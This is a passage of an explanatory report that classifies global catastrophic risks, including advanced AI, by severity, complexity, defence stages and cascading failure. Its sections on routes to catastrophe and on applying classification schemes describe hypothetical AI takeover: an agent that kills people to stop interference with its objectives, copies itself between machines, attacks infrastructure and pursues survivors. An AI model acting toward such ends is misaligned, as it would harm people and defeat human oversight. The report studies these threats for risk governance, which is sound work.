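# Advanced AI as a Global Catastrophic Risk: Complexity, Tractability and Governance

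## What global catastrophic risks are and how they are sorted

A global catastrophic risk is the possibility of serious damage to human well-being worldwide. The standard examples are asteroid impacts, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and many researchers now add advanced AI. People who compare these risks sort them by how severe they are, how they start and spread, how complex they are (roughly, how far their parts interact in ways that prevent prediction) and how readily people can reduce them. The sorting matters in practice because a government that thinks of AI as something like an asteroid will pay for different precautions from one that thinks of it as something like a pandemic.

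The definition of a global catastrophic risk goes back to Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection of essays on dangers including volcanoes, tyranny and runaway physics experiments. They count an influenza pandemic that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion as a global catastrophe, even if some region of the world escapes it, but not an earthquake that kills 10,000 people or does $10 billion of damage. They deliberately left the term vague between those points. Many past events qualify, including the Black Death, both world wars and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward.

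Bostrom and Cirkovic describe the severity of a risk with three variables. Scope is the number of people affected, from a single person to every generation that could come to exist. Intensity is whether the event affects them imperceptibly, endurably or terminally, where "terminal" covers both death and a permanent, drastic loss of quality of life. Probability is how likely the event is given the available evidence. A global catastrophic risk is at least global in scope and at least endurable in intensity. An existential risk is trans-generational and terminal, because it threatens human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Every existential risk is therefore a global catastrophic risk, but most global catastrophes on record were far from existential. People rebuilt after the world wars and learned from them, but no one would be left to learn from an extinction,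 so precautions against existential risks have to work the first time.

The evidence behind the probabilities varies widely. Astronomers have traced the paths of about 95% of asteroids wider than a kilometre, and *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites an estimated 1 in 120,000 chance that one that large will hit Earth in the coming century. There is no comparable record for advanced AI or a global totalitarian regime. Bostrom and Cirkovic include such risks anyway, arguing that a field limited to well-measured dangers would miss many of the largest ones.

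### Where to set the threshold

Fisher and Sandberg (2022), in *A safe governance space for humanity*, call a risk serious if it would probably harm tens of millions of people or cost trillions of dollars. They credit the criterion to Bostrom and Cirkovic, but it is looser than the 2008 wording, which referred to 10 million deaths. A recession, for example, can harm tens of millions of people but kill few of them. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish non-profit, sets the threshold much higher, at the death of a tenth of the world's population, which is now over 800 million people.

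Some famous disasters meet one definition but not the other. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, by the estimates that ÓhÉigeartaigh collects, so it was a global catastrophe by Fisher and Sandberg's definition but falls below the threshold of a tenth. A nuclear war between Russia and the United States might fall above or below that threshold. Xia and colleagues, whose climate modelling he cites, estimate that more than five billion people would die, mostly from famine, while Reisner and colleagues expect less soot in the atmosphere and milder effects.

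Using their low threshold, Fisher and Sandberg list eighteen threats, including unaligned AI (AI whose goals diverge from human ones) and asteroid impact. They also include political polarisation and rising inequality, which could hardly kill a tenth of humanity except by contributing to something worse. A wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks that cost trillions of dollars would pass the low threshold but fall far short of the high one, so two people who disagree about whether AI is a global catastrophic risk may only be using different thresholds. The looser definition is more useful for comparing AI with other dangers because it does not fix in advance how bad an AI catastrophe must be. Lawmakers have also set their own thresholds.

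### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

A death toll gives no idea of how the deaths come about. For that, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, borrow three terms from the study of disasters, and an earthquake illustrates all of them. The hazard is the event or process that could directly cause the catastrophe, here the shaking of the ground. Vulnerability means the properties of a system that determine how much damage a hazard does to it: brittle brick houses, say, or a fire service too small for the city. Exposure is the contact between hazard and vulnerability, which in this case depends on how many of those houses stand in the earthquake zone. Liu and colleagues write the relation as a product:

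risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

People can't prevent earthquakes, but they can reduce the risk by building differently or building elsewhere. A population living in tents, for example, would face little danger.

Liu and colleagues think that research on existential risk has concentrated too much on hazards. Historians of collapse have found that small shocks can bring down an already fragile society, and someone looking only for spectacular hazards would overlook both the shock and the fragility. Liu and colleagues make an exception for hazards so enormous that vulnerability and exposure hardly matter, such as a physics experiment that made the Earth's neighbourhood uninhabitable. Much of the dispute about AI is over whether a system far more capable than people would be another such hazard.

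### Advanced AI and its routes to catastrophe

"Advanced AI" here means general-purpose AI at least as capable as the strongest current models, including systems that exceed human ability. The term covers both software in daily use and systems that nobody has built, so an argument that holds for one may not hold for the other.

Researchers usually distinguish three routes from AI to catastrophe. One is misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to do harm. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes AI that makes warfare more destructive, and AI that advances sciences such as biology faster than anyone can govern them, which would put more dangerous tools within reach of people who want them.

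Another is loss of control, in which a highly capable system pursues goals that its developers did not intend and they cannot stop it. An AI takeover is the extreme form. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, imagine an AI agent that learns unexpectedly fast and kills people before they can interfere with its objectives. ÓhÉigeartaigh considers loss of control the most discussed of the routes he reviews and the most directly tied to extinction, but adds that many leading researchers think such an outcome highly unlikely.

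Harm can also come through social structures, without a malicious user or a runaway system. Liu and colleagues give the example of AI surveillance good enough to locate a rival's hidden nuclear forces. Deterrence depends on those forces surviving a first strike, so better surveillance alone could make war more likely. They also worry that propaganda and unemployment could erode the trust that countries need to cooperate against any global threat. These routes mix in practice. For example, an arms race is a social structure that might push a developer into deploying a system it cannot control.

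### Sorting risks by what fails

In *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018) analyse every global catastrophe scenario under three headings: the critical system that breaks down, the mechanism that spreads the harm worldwide, and the failure to prevent or contain it. A failed harvest in one region, for example, would threaten humanity only if the harm spread worldwide and was not contained.

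A critical system is any system or process whose disturbance, beyond some limit, could sharply reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. Avin and colleagues sort these systems into seven groups: physical, biogeochemical, cellular, anatomical, whole-organism, ecological and sociotechnological. Systems later in this list rely on earlier ones. Modern agriculture, for instance, needs living crops, which need sunlight. But the later systems keep the population at its present size, and losing them could do more harm than the event that disabled them.

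Harm can spread through three groups of mechanisms. Natural processes such as winds and ocean currents can carry dust or toxins around the planet. Human networks, such as airlines and the internet, can also spread harm. The third group is replicators, which copy themselves. Avin and colleagues include computer worms and infectious ideas in this group, along with viruses. The mechanisms often combine, as when a virus travels by plane.

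Prevention can fail at the level of individuals, in relations between people, in institutions, or beyond any single institution. The 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant is an example of an institutional failure, because the authorities that supervised the nuclear industry were also supposed to promote it.

Avin and colleagues apply the scheme to an asteroid impact. The impact raises dust, which the atmosphere carries around the world. The dust blocks sunlight for long enough to ruin the global food system, which is the critical system in this case. Prevention fails because people lack the technology to deflect the asteroid.

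Their eight worked scenarios include weaponised AI but not an AI takeover, so applying the scheme to a takeover takes some guesswork. Suppose an AI agent starts by attacking digital infrastructure. The critical systems would then be sociotechnological ones (power, communications, health care and security). The harm would spread through human networks, and if the agent copied itself from machine to machine, it would also be a digital replicator. Prevention could fail at several levels at once. Engineers might misread a warning, a company might gain more from releasing the system than from testing it, and rival governments might fail to agree on limits.

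The two cases differ most in how they threaten critical systems. Scientists can trace the physical pathway from an asteroid impact to famine. An agent that chooses its means could attack the power grid, release a pathogen, or make the environment uninhabitable, so protecting one critical system would only partly reduce the risk.

### Sorting risks by where people could stop them

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues look only at extinction risks and classify them by how people might prevent extinction. A process that kills everyone has to start, grow to global scale and then reach the last survivors. A layer of defence could stop it at each stage. Prevention keeps the catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience lets some people survive and rebuild. The researchers assign every risk one class for each stage.

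| Stage and defence | Class | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Origin (prevention) | Natural | No people set it off |
| | Unseen | A few people set it off, unaware of the danger |
| | Accident | A few people set it off, aware of the danger but not intending harm |
| | Malicious | A few people set it off on purpose |
| | Latent | Many people contribute, unaware of the damage |
| | Commons | Many people know of the damage and fail to coordinate against it |
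| | Conflict | Many people do harm deliberately, as in war |
| Scaling (response) | Large | The damage is already global when people can first react |
| | Leverage | The damage grows in a few huge steps |
| | Cascading | The damage grows in many moderate steps |
| Endgame (resilience) | Ubiquity | The harm is everywhere that people could live |
| | Vector | People carry the harm with them |
| | Agency | Someone or something deliberately pursues the survivors |
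| | Habitat | The environment can no longer support people |
| | Capability | Society loses an ability that it needs for long-term survival |

The probability of extinction from a given risk is then a product:

p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that the risk causes a catastrophe, g the probability that the catastrophe becomes global, and e the probability that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. In an invented example, c is 0.1, g is 0.5 and e is 0.02, so p is 0.001. Cutting c by 0.05 would halve p, while cutting g by 0.05 would lower it by only a tenth. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that planners should compare relative changes and ask which probability they can halve the most times for the money. A large budget is usually best spread across all three, because the easy reductions in each run out.

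An asteroid large enough to cause an "impact winter" is a natural, large, habitat risk. Once it hits, nobody has time to contain the damage, so g is close to 1 and money spent on lowering g is mostly wasted. The money should go to finding and deflecting asteroids, and to securing food for survivors.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues class their AI takeover scenario as an unseen, leverage, agency risk. It is unseen because, when they wrote, they knew of no machine-learning algorithm that could behave this way. It scales by leverage if one algorithmic advance gives the agent most of its power, though they say it might scale by a fast cascade instead. It is an agency risk because the system deliberately pursues people.

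The label "unseen" now seems out of date. In 2023 many leading technologists signed an open letter that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, so a developer who builds a dangerous system today can hardly claim that nobody had raised the possibility. By the scheme's own definitions, the scenario now looks more like an accident, which changes the remedies. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend horizon scanning and general habits of caution against unseen risks. They also recommend fail-safe design, strict operating routines and insurance against accidents, and in some cases replacing the technology with a safer one.

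The other two labels are less encouraging. Leverage leaves few chances to intervene, though blocking a single step would achieve a great deal. An agent can anticipate the survivors' plans, which makes shelters and food stores a weaker defence. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues still think that isolated, permanently staffed refuges might help. But if g and e are both high and hard to lower, then under their rule for spending, most of the money would go to prevention.

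### How the choice of scheme changes the remedies

Avin and colleagues designed their scheme to show where different causes do the same damage. Asteroids, volcanic super-eruptions and nuclear war could all block sunlight, so a way of producing food without photosynthesis would help against all three. It therefore looks like a better investment than it would if asteroids were studied alone, though Avin and colleagues add that the decision must also take account of probability, cost and effectiveness. For AI, the same reasoning favours digital systems that can withstand both error and attack, since these would be useful whether the attacker was a person or a program.

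That strength can also make the scheme misleading. Natural and engineered pandemics may strike the same systems and spread in the same way, yet Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that they may call for different policies, because restricting access to dangerous information does nothing about a virus that jumps from an animal. Similarly, an engineer at a power company might be unable to tell whether a criminal gang had used AI to shut down the grid or an AI system had done so on its own. Police work and limits on who may use the model would help against the gang, but the developer's testing and containment matter far more against a system acting on its own.

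Resilience also involves trade-offs. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of which places would best withstand seven kinds of catastrophe, including large-scale cyberattacks, found no place resilient to all seven. Australia did well against the widest range, but even it would need continued trade. Isolation and self-sufficiency protect a country in many of the scenarios, but such advantages often conflict, so preparing for one catastrophe can leave a country more vulnerable to another.

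Some AI outcomes fit neither scheme. Both schemes deal with mass death, so neither has a class for a takeover that left people alive but permanently powerless, though that would be an existential catastrophe. Harm through social structures is also hard to classify because it may kill nobody directly. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would treat much of it as a "risk factor", meaning a condition that weakens the defences against many risks at once. Their example is a regional war that makes global cooperation harder. A list of hazards alone would omit such factors.

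## The difference between complicated and complex risks

Two risks that threaten the same number of people can call for very different precautions, depending on whether they come from outside society or from the way society works. *Governing Complexity* (Kreienkamp and Pegram, 2020) therefore proposes sorting global catastrophic risks by complexity as well as severity. It defines a risk's complexity as the degree to which systems produce and amplify it. For example, farming that expands into wild habitats helps produce pandemics by bringing people into contact with new viruses, and air travel then amplifies the pandemics.

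An asteroid impact scores low on this measure because it is largely external to human systems. Kreienkamp and Pegram also rate nuclear war low because a limited number of people make the key decisions. They rate climate change, biodiversity loss and pandemics high, and think some AI risks may belong there too.

The difference affects how researchers study a risk. According to *Resilience*, a 2026 paper on how systems break down and recover, a broad description of a town is enough to estimate earthquake damage, because the town plays no part in causing the earthquake. But when a system creates the conditions for its own failure, as a banking system can, researchers have to model its parts and how they affect one another.

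### Jet engines and emergency units

A jet engine is the standard example of a complicated system. It has thousands of parts, but the relations between them are fixed, so an engineer can take the engine apart, study each piece and predict how the whole will run. The same cause produces the same fault every time. Kreienkamp and Pegram think complicated problems suit expert planning, a clear division of tasks and fixed rules, and they count the international control of ozone-depleting chemicals as a success for these methods.

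A hospital emergency unit may have fewer parts than an engine, but *Complex Systems and International Governance* (Orsini, Le Prestre et al., 2019) lists it among typical complex systems, along with wild bee colonies. The unit is open because it constantly exchanges people and information with its surroundings, so the closure of a hospital across town changes its workload. It is also nonlinear, which means that effects are out of proportion to their causes. Ten extra patients make little difference on a quiet morning but can bring a full unit to a standstill. Finally, it is self-organising, since doctors and nurses rearrange their work in response to one another without waiting for an overall plan.

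These interactions produce emergence, which is behaviour of the whole that nobody could find by studying the parts one at a time. John Holland, a pioneer of complexity research, thought that emergence separated the complex from the complicated. But *Emergence* (2025), a review covering several sciences, reports no consensus on what emergence is or why it matters, and quotes Holland's admission that he had no concise definition of it.

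The parts of a complex system usually follow rules, and Kreienkamp and Pegram argue that observers can recognise repeated patterns and broad directions of change. A hospital manager, for example, can expect next January to be busy without knowing how long a particular patient will wait.

### Complexity as a matter of degree

In the collection by Orsini and colleagues, the political scientist Malte Brosig describes two extremes. At one are open systems with an almost unlimited number of participants, where nobody can trace clear causes and order arises with no one in charge. At the other are closed, linear systems under central control. Few systems in world politics fit either extreme completely, and Brosig calls the large space between them "restricted complexity".

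A system of restricted complexity is semi-open, with many but not unlimited participants. Events in it have several causes, which researchers can still identify. Authority is dispersed among many bodies, and none is in overall command. Brosig's example is the international response to wars in Africa. The United Nations, the African Union, the European Union and various regional bodies may all send missions, and nobody knows beforehand exactly which will do what. Yet they tend to arrive at a division of labour, and each has interests and doctrines that make some of its behaviour predictable.

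Kreienkamp and Pegram adopt the idea because it allows for problems with both complicated and complex parts. They also cite work that treats complexity as a continuum. In that work, a system is more complex if its parts are more numerous, varied and densely connected, operate on more scales and interact more with their surroundings. Kreienkamp and Pegram do not turn this into a numerical scale, so ranking catastrophes by complexity still takes judgement.

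### Complexity and ignorance

Some of what looks complex may only be unfamiliar, as a jet engine would have been to a medieval blacksmith. Kreienkamp and Pegram therefore separate ontological complexity, which comes from the properties of the system itself, from epistemological complexity, which depends on how well people currently understand it. Research can remove only epistemological complexity.

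*Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016) illustrates the difference with comets and dice. Better data and models improve predictions of when a comet will return, but even a perfect forecast of a die roll gives only the odds.

An experiment by Salganik and colleagues suggests that some social outcomes depend at least partly on chance. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes how they ran an online cultural market in several "parallel worlds", which started out identical and then developed separately. The final rankings differed dramatically from one world to another because social influence magnified the effects of chance. The products were the same in every world, so nobody could have predicted the winners by studying the products alone.

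Such markets are still partly predictable. In a study covered by the same review, Shulman and colleagues found that on Last.fm, Flickr, Goodreads and Twitter, how fast an item first spread was a good guide to its short-term success. Predictions made without timing information were much worse. Forecasters may therefore learn more about such a system by watching it develop than by examining its parts beforehand.

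The opposite mistake is to assume that something can't be predicted because we don't yet know how to predict it. Meteorologists have long held that small errors grow too fast for detailed weather forecasts to be useful beyond about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenged this in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They adjusted the starting conditions for GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, in twice-daily forecasts covering 2020. The adjustments cut the average error at ten days by 86%, and the forecasts kept some skill beyond 30 days.

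Nobody yet knows whether forecasters can find such starting conditions in real time. The adjustments helped a second model, Pangu-Weather, much less, reducing its error by at most 21%, so some of them probably compensated for faults in GraphCast. Even so, the two-week limit seems to come partly from the atmosphere itself and partly from forecasters' limited knowledge of it.

*On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) argues that any claim of unpredictability is relative to the information forecasters hold. Anyone who calls a risk complex because experts failed to predict it should therefore say what the experts knew. The same caution applies to missing probabilities. Frank Knight used "risk" for cases where people know the probabilities and "uncertainty" for cases where their information is too imprecise to give any. Fisher and Sandberg think many global catastrophic risks are uncertainties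 in Knight's sense, which could be because the risks are complex or because data are lacking.

### Five features of a complex risk

Fisher and Sandberg treat global catastrophic risks as complex adaptive networks, meaning networks whose parts change in response to one another. They list five typical features:

- Connectivity: the parts form a network.
- Self-organisation: the parts shape the system's behaviour by interacting, and they change together over time.
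- Distributed control: no central mechanism runs the system, which leaves little room for control from above or outside.
- Sensitive dependence: a small change in one part can cause large and often unpredictable changes elsewhere.
- Emergent order: nobody can predict the behaviour of the whole just by understanding the individual parts.

They then look for these features in each of their eighteen threats. Their entries for four of them, slightly simplified, are as follows.

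| Feature | Climate change | Pandemics | Great power war | Asteroid impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Feedbacks between air, land, living things and society | Transport and social networks | (Alliances help to drive it) | No entry |
| Self-organisation | Ecosystems and economies respond to climate and policy | Pathogens evolve; research and misinformation change people's responses | Each side responds to the other; all affected parts of society respond | Disaster response |
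| Distributed control | Many governments and economies | Individuals, societies and international organisations | (Sovereign states) | No entry |
| Sensitive dependence | Chaotic weather; tipping points | Exponential growth; containment succeeds or fails | Incidents escalate; war is partly random | Timing and size determine the place and type of damage |
| Emergent order | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the human response |

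Climate change and pandemics have all five features. Great power war does too, although Fisher and Sandberg put two of its entries in brackets, apparently to mark a weaker fit. An asteroid impact has no network or distributed control, and self-organisation and emergent order appear only in how people respond to it.

The asteroid does show sensitive dependence, since it could hit the sea instead of a city if it arrived a few minutes later. But astronomers who had tracked it well could calculate where it would land. Sensitive dependence prevents prediction only when people can't measure the starting conditions accurately enough.

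Fisher and Sandberg write that every threat has most or all of the features, but their table doesn't support this. For genocidal totalitarianism, they fill in only connectivity and put a question mark under emergent order. They also set no threshold for counting a feature as present, so a "yes" can refer to the whole course of a pandemic or just to the relief effort after an asteroid impact. The table is therefore a poor way to score risks, but it helps show where a risk's complexity lies, which for an asteroid impact is almost entirely in the aftermath.

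### COVID-19 as a mixed case

A pandemic poses both complicated and complex problems. In 2020, Kreienkamp and Pegram described developing, producing and distributing a COVID-19 vaccine as the kind of task that suits a "jet engine solution". Scientists could isolate the problem, divide the work among experts and test the results. The fit was still imperfect, because vaccine research involves trial and error and immune systems can react unexpectedly.

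Persuading people to take the vaccine was a different kind of problem. Fisher and Sandberg describe how some authorities sounded overconfident early in the pandemic, which people later took as evidence that the authorities knew little. Some then resisted masks and vaccines, infections rose, governments imposed stricter rules, and the rules provoked demonstrations. The measures changed the public behaviour they depended on, a problem that a mechanic does not face because engine parts do not react to what people say.

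The effects also reached beyond health. Kreienkamp and Pegram report that United Nations officials warned that countries' responses to the virus were disrupting supply chains and might cause a global food crisis. A policy that made sense for one country could create a problem when many countries adopted it. Other effects were harmless or even welcome. Fisher and Sandberg mention that more endangered sea turtles nested successfully on the empty beaches.

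The pandemic was still governable. Hong Kong and New Zealand suppressed exponential growth in infections with measures they could tighten or relax, although outbreaks recurred and closed borders caused serious social harm.

Cooperation between states was another weakness. The World Health Organization (WHO) could not make governments share information or follow its advice. It asked for $31.3 billion to help poorer countries, and by the end of July 2020 it was $27.9 billion short. Kreienkamp and Pegram treat this as part of the same complexity, but states' conflicting interests are not necessarily hard to understand.

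ANZSOG's *Beyond wickedness in policy problems* (2026) summarises work by Lazo, Kerstens and Greco that distinguishes "system complexity", meaning many interacting parts, from "stakeholder divergence", meaning differences in values, interests and power. Allocating hospital resources during the pandemic involved a complex system but relatively little disagreement about the goal. Policies on remote work involved a manageable system and a lot of disagreement. The WHO's funding shortfall looks more like the remote-work case, since the reasons governments might keep their money were clear without a model of feedback loops. The WHO needed bargaining power rather than the better modelling that could help a hospital allocate its beds.

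### The dispute over nuclear war

Kreienkamp and Pegram's low rating for nuclear war seems inconsistent with their own definition. They rate it low because few people make the key decisions, but the definition is about how far systems produce and amplify a risk. Rivalries, alliances and arms races would help produce a nuclear war, so it would come from inside human systems, unlike an asteroid. The global food system could then amplify it, since most of the deaths in the worst estimates come from famine. Fisher and Sandberg's entries for great power war also support a higher rating, although they are less sure about weapons of mass destruction as a separate threat, for which they put a question mark under emergent order.

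Behaviour can be hard to predict even when only a few people make the decisions. Two leaders in a crisis each have to guess what the other will do, and each may change plans in response. *Uncertainty and complexity in nuclear decision-making* (Unal, Cournoyer and colleagues, 2022) finds complexity in weapons policy, in the security environment and in individual decisions. It examines a Soviet false alarm and NATO's Able Archer exercise, both in 1983, and a Norwegian rocket launch that caused alarm in 1995. Nuclear states have procedures to prevent accidental use, but the paper argues that intuition, bias and perception also affected decisions in these incidents.

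This evidence is limited, partly because historians disagree about whether Able Archer was a close call at all. Unal and colleagues set that dispute aside as irrelevant to their purpose, but it matters for judging the risk, because an exercise that never came near to war shows little about how one might start. An officer's hunch may also be hard to predict without being emergent, since it could come from one person under pressure, with no interaction involved.

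Ford (2021), in *Complexity and Nuclear Risk Reduction*, offers a way to reconcile the two sides. He calls a system complex when its parts are diverse, interconnected and able to adapt to one another, all to a significant degree but not to the point of chaos. The international security system fits this definition. He argues that a country's nuclear forces and their command system are mostly very complicated rather than complex, because their components are connected but do not change strategy in response to one another.

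That seems broadly right, though people within a command system can still doubt a warning or depart from procedure, which engine parts can't do. The causes of nuclear war would then be complex, while the systems for waging it would be largely complicated. The small number of decision-makers matters in a different way, because it limits how many governments have to cooperate to prevent a war. Ford expects the danger to grow as more countries acquire nuclear weapons. Kreienkamp and Pegram's low rating is more convincing as a claim about who must agree than about how predictable a crisis would be.

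### Whether "complex" explains anything

A sceptic might suspect that "complex" is only an impressive word for whatever experts failed to predict. In the Institute for Futures Studies' *The wicked, wicked problems*, the philosophers Gustaf Arrhenius and Joe Roussos make a similar complaint about "wicked problems", a popular term for social problems that resist clear definition and have no final solution. They argue that several of the usual criteria are so vague that either every social problem is wicked or almost none is. They conclude that "wicked" is a dramatic label with no clear conditions for use and no clear consequences for research or policy.

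Some accounts of complexity are open to the same criticism. Unal and colleagues associate complex systems with "unknown unknowns", meaning incidents or errors that the user can't know about beforehand. If a system is complex because its errors can't be known beforehand, its complexity can't also explain why those errors surprised anyone.

Contributors to the 2019 collection also have doubts. Peter Haas argues that complexity theory is "a deceptive metaphor" when used to understand how to govern complexity. Philipp Pattberg and Oscar Widerberg searched nearly 746,000 articles on politics, law and public administration, and found 1,966 with "complexity" or "complex systems" in the title, abstract or keywords. Only 74 of these mentioned complex systems.

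The best reply is to define complexity by a system's structure, not by the surprises it causes. Orsini and Le Prestre warn against confusing the characteristics that identify a complex system with the way it behaves. Before anything goes wrong, researchers can check how many parts a system has, how varied and connected they are, and how open the system is to its surroundings. They can then test whether systems with that structure behave unexpectedly. Salganik's experiment supports this reply. Every world began with the same products, so interactions between participants could explain why the rankings diverged, but differences in quality could not.

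The reply also shows which of Fisher and Sandberg's features help explain a system's behaviour. People can often observe connectivity and distributed control in advance, but emergent order is part of the behaviour that needs explaining, so a "yes" in that row adds little without further detail.

COVID-19 offers modest support for classifying problems as complicated or complex. In October 2020, before most countries had approved a vaccine, Kreienkamp and Pegram warned that persuading people to take one would be a complex challenge even if developing it was not. Fisher and Sandberg later recorded people's reluctance to be vaccinated. But researchers were already studying public distrust of vaccines, so someone could have given the same warning without complexity theory. A stronger test would classify many problems in advance and then check whether experts predicted the complicated ones better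 when they had equally good information about both kinds.

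## How connections turn local failures into global ones

A risk can be complex without being catastrophic. A local failure can do worldwide damage only if it spreads through the links between the parts of a system without dying out. Whether it spreads that far depends on how the parts respond to one another.

### Feedback and tipping points

Feedback occurs when a change in one part of a system has effects that return to that part. Negative feedback counteracts the original change. For example, if a baker runs short of flour and raises the price of bread, people buy less and the flour lasts longer. Positive feedback adds to the original change, whether the result is good or bad.

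Export bans during food shortages can create positive feedback. A bad harvest pushes up the world price of grain, and a government bans exports to keep grain at home. Importers then have less to buy, so the price rises again, which gives other governments a reason to ban exports too. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) reports that trade restrictions in response to food price shocks usually raise prices further. High prices also encourage farmers to plant more, but this negative feedback is slower because crops take months to grow, while a ban can take effect overnight.

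Arnscheidt and colleagues picture a system as a ball on a hilly landscape. While negative feedback dominates, the ball sits in a valley and rolls back after a small push. A tipping point is the crest between two valleys. Once the ball passes the crest, positive feedback carries it down the other side, and bringing it back takes far more effort than the last small push. A system can tip because of one large shock, or because slow changes have made its valley so shallow that an ordinary shock is enough.

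Negative feedback can be harmful, because it would also hold a system in the second valley, which might be a collapsed society. Scientists have looked for signs that a system is close to tipping, but Arnscheidt and colleagues note that these signs have so far explained past shifts better than they have predicted new ones.

A cascade, in which one failure causes others, can do great damage without any tipping point, but most cascades stop after a step or two.

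### From a hazard to a catastrophe

Arnscheidt and colleagues divide the causes of a global catastrophe into four parts: hazards, amplification, vulnerability and latent risk.

Human society creates many of the most worrying hazards, including nuclear weapons, climate change and advanced AI. Some of these come from relatively few actors. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and 78 fossil-fuel producers account for more than 70% of cumulative carbon dioxide emissions. But Arnscheidt and colleagues think the actors aren't solely to blame, because competition rewards what benefits a single company or state, even if it endangers everyone else.

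Amplification occurs when a hazard causes far more damage than its direct impact. In March 2021 the container ship *Ever Given* blocked the Suez Canal, and the disruption cost billions of dollars in lost trade income. Arnscheidt and colleagues rightly consider this a clear demonstration of amplification, but it was far from a global catastrophe. Other ships could wait or sail around Africa, so the delays spread widely and then faded. Export bans are more worrying because people's responses to the first shortage make the next one worse.

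Vulnerability, unlike amplification, exists before anything goes wrong. Arnscheidt and colleagues, who count much of exposure as part of it, think three trends have made the world more vulnerable:

- Connections have multiplied. The number of air passengers doubled from 2 billion to 4 billion a year between 2000 and 2019.
- Diversity has fallen. Food production increasingly depends on a few staple grains, a few companies and a few countries.
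- People rely more on advanced technology, and often lose the older skills and equipment that could replace it.

The trends are easy to document, but their overall effect on the risk of catastrophe is harder to establish. The same trade that spreads a price shock also lets a country import food after a failed harvest. Arnscheidt and colleagues accept that connections and technology help people absorb smaller shocks, but argue that both make the worst outcomes more likely and more severe.

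Latent risk is dormant now but would become active if conditions changed. For example, one proposal for cooling the planet is to spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If a war stopped the spraying, the suppressed warming would arrive very quickly. Fossil fuel depletion is another example. People have already burned most of the easily accessible fuel, so survivors of a collapse might be unable to repeat the industrial revolution, although they could at least scavenge metal from ruined cities. Arnscheidt and colleagues admit that one could describe all this as hazards and vulnerabilities changing over time. The separate label is still useful because it draws attention to choices that are safe only if nothing else goes wrong.

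The framework sorts causes but does not measure them. In particular, it does not show how much stronger the links between parts must become before small failures turn into large ones.

### The simplest model of a cascade

Suppose each failure causes, on average, m others. One initial failure then leads to m failures in the next round, m² in the round after that, and so on. If m is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

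1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m)

This gives 2 failures at m = 0.5 and 20 at m = 0.95. The table also shows how often a cascade stops at the first failure, assuming the number of further failures each one causes follows a Poisson distribution, a standard choice for counts of rare, independent events.

| m | Expected total failures | Cascades that stop at the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% |
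| 0.8 | 5 | 45% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 39% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% |

As m rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the last column hardly changes, but the expected total rises tenfold. Someone who judged the system by how often a failure stayed isolated would miss most of the increase in danger. The formula also shows that prevention is most effective when m is close to 1. Cutting m from 0.95 to 0.90 halves the expected total, whereas cutting it from 0.50 to 0.45 lowers the total only from 2 to about 1.8.

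When m is above 1, a cascade can run through the whole system, but it can also die out early if the first few failures happen to cause no others. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* applies the same reasoning to disease, where m is the average number of people each case infects. It gives the probability that an outbreak starting with n cases dies out by chance as 1/mⁿ. At m = 2, that probability is 1/2 for one case and 1/8 for three. Outcomes above the threshold therefore tend to be either very small or very large, a two-peaked pattern that *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai model* (2020) describes for power failures. Exactly at the threshold, cascades come in all sizes, with large ones much rarer than small ones.

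### What the model leaves out

Power companies record their failures in enough detail to test the model. Dobson, Carrington and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data*, studied 10,942 automatic power-line outages that a North American utility recorded over 14 years. They grouped outages less than an hour apart into 6,687 cascades, 84% of which stopped at the first round. Each outage led to an average of 0.28 others, or 0.13 in cascades without bad weather and 0.55 in cascades with it.

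The formula gives a total of about 1.1 outages for each initial outage in calm conditions and 2.2 in bad weather. The bad-weather figure may be too high, because a storm can bring down several lines independently within an hour and the method counts them all as one cascade.

A more serious problem is that the model keeps m constant. *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric in utility line outage data* (Dobson, 2018) found from the same records that the longer a cascade had lasted, the more likely it was to continue. The distribution fitted to the data implies that about 1 cascade in 200 lasts for ten rounds or more. If m stayed at 0.28, a cascade that began with one outage would last that long at most about once in 100,000 times. An engineer who extrapolated from the average would therefore underestimate the frequency of long cascades by a factor of several hundred.

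Counting only one kind of failure can also mislead. Qi, Ju and Sun simulated blackouts on a standard test grid in *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages With Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014), tracking failed lines, isolated substations and lost power supply together. The grid was closer to the threshold than it appeared when they tracked each kind separately.

The model also leaves out which parts are connected, how much strain each can take and how people respond once they notice trouble. In a real grid, power from a failed line shifts to other lines, so the next one to fail may be hundreds of miles away. Grid operators can stop the failures by cutting supply to some customers, while governments facing a food shortage can make it spread faster by banning exports. A measured m therefore summarises past behaviour and may be a poor guide once conditions or responses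 change.

### Networks that depend on each other

On 28 September 2003 a blackout affected much of Italy. Power stations shut down, which disabled parts of the communication network that controlled the grid, and this caused more stations to fail. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) models this kind of mutual dependence mathematically.

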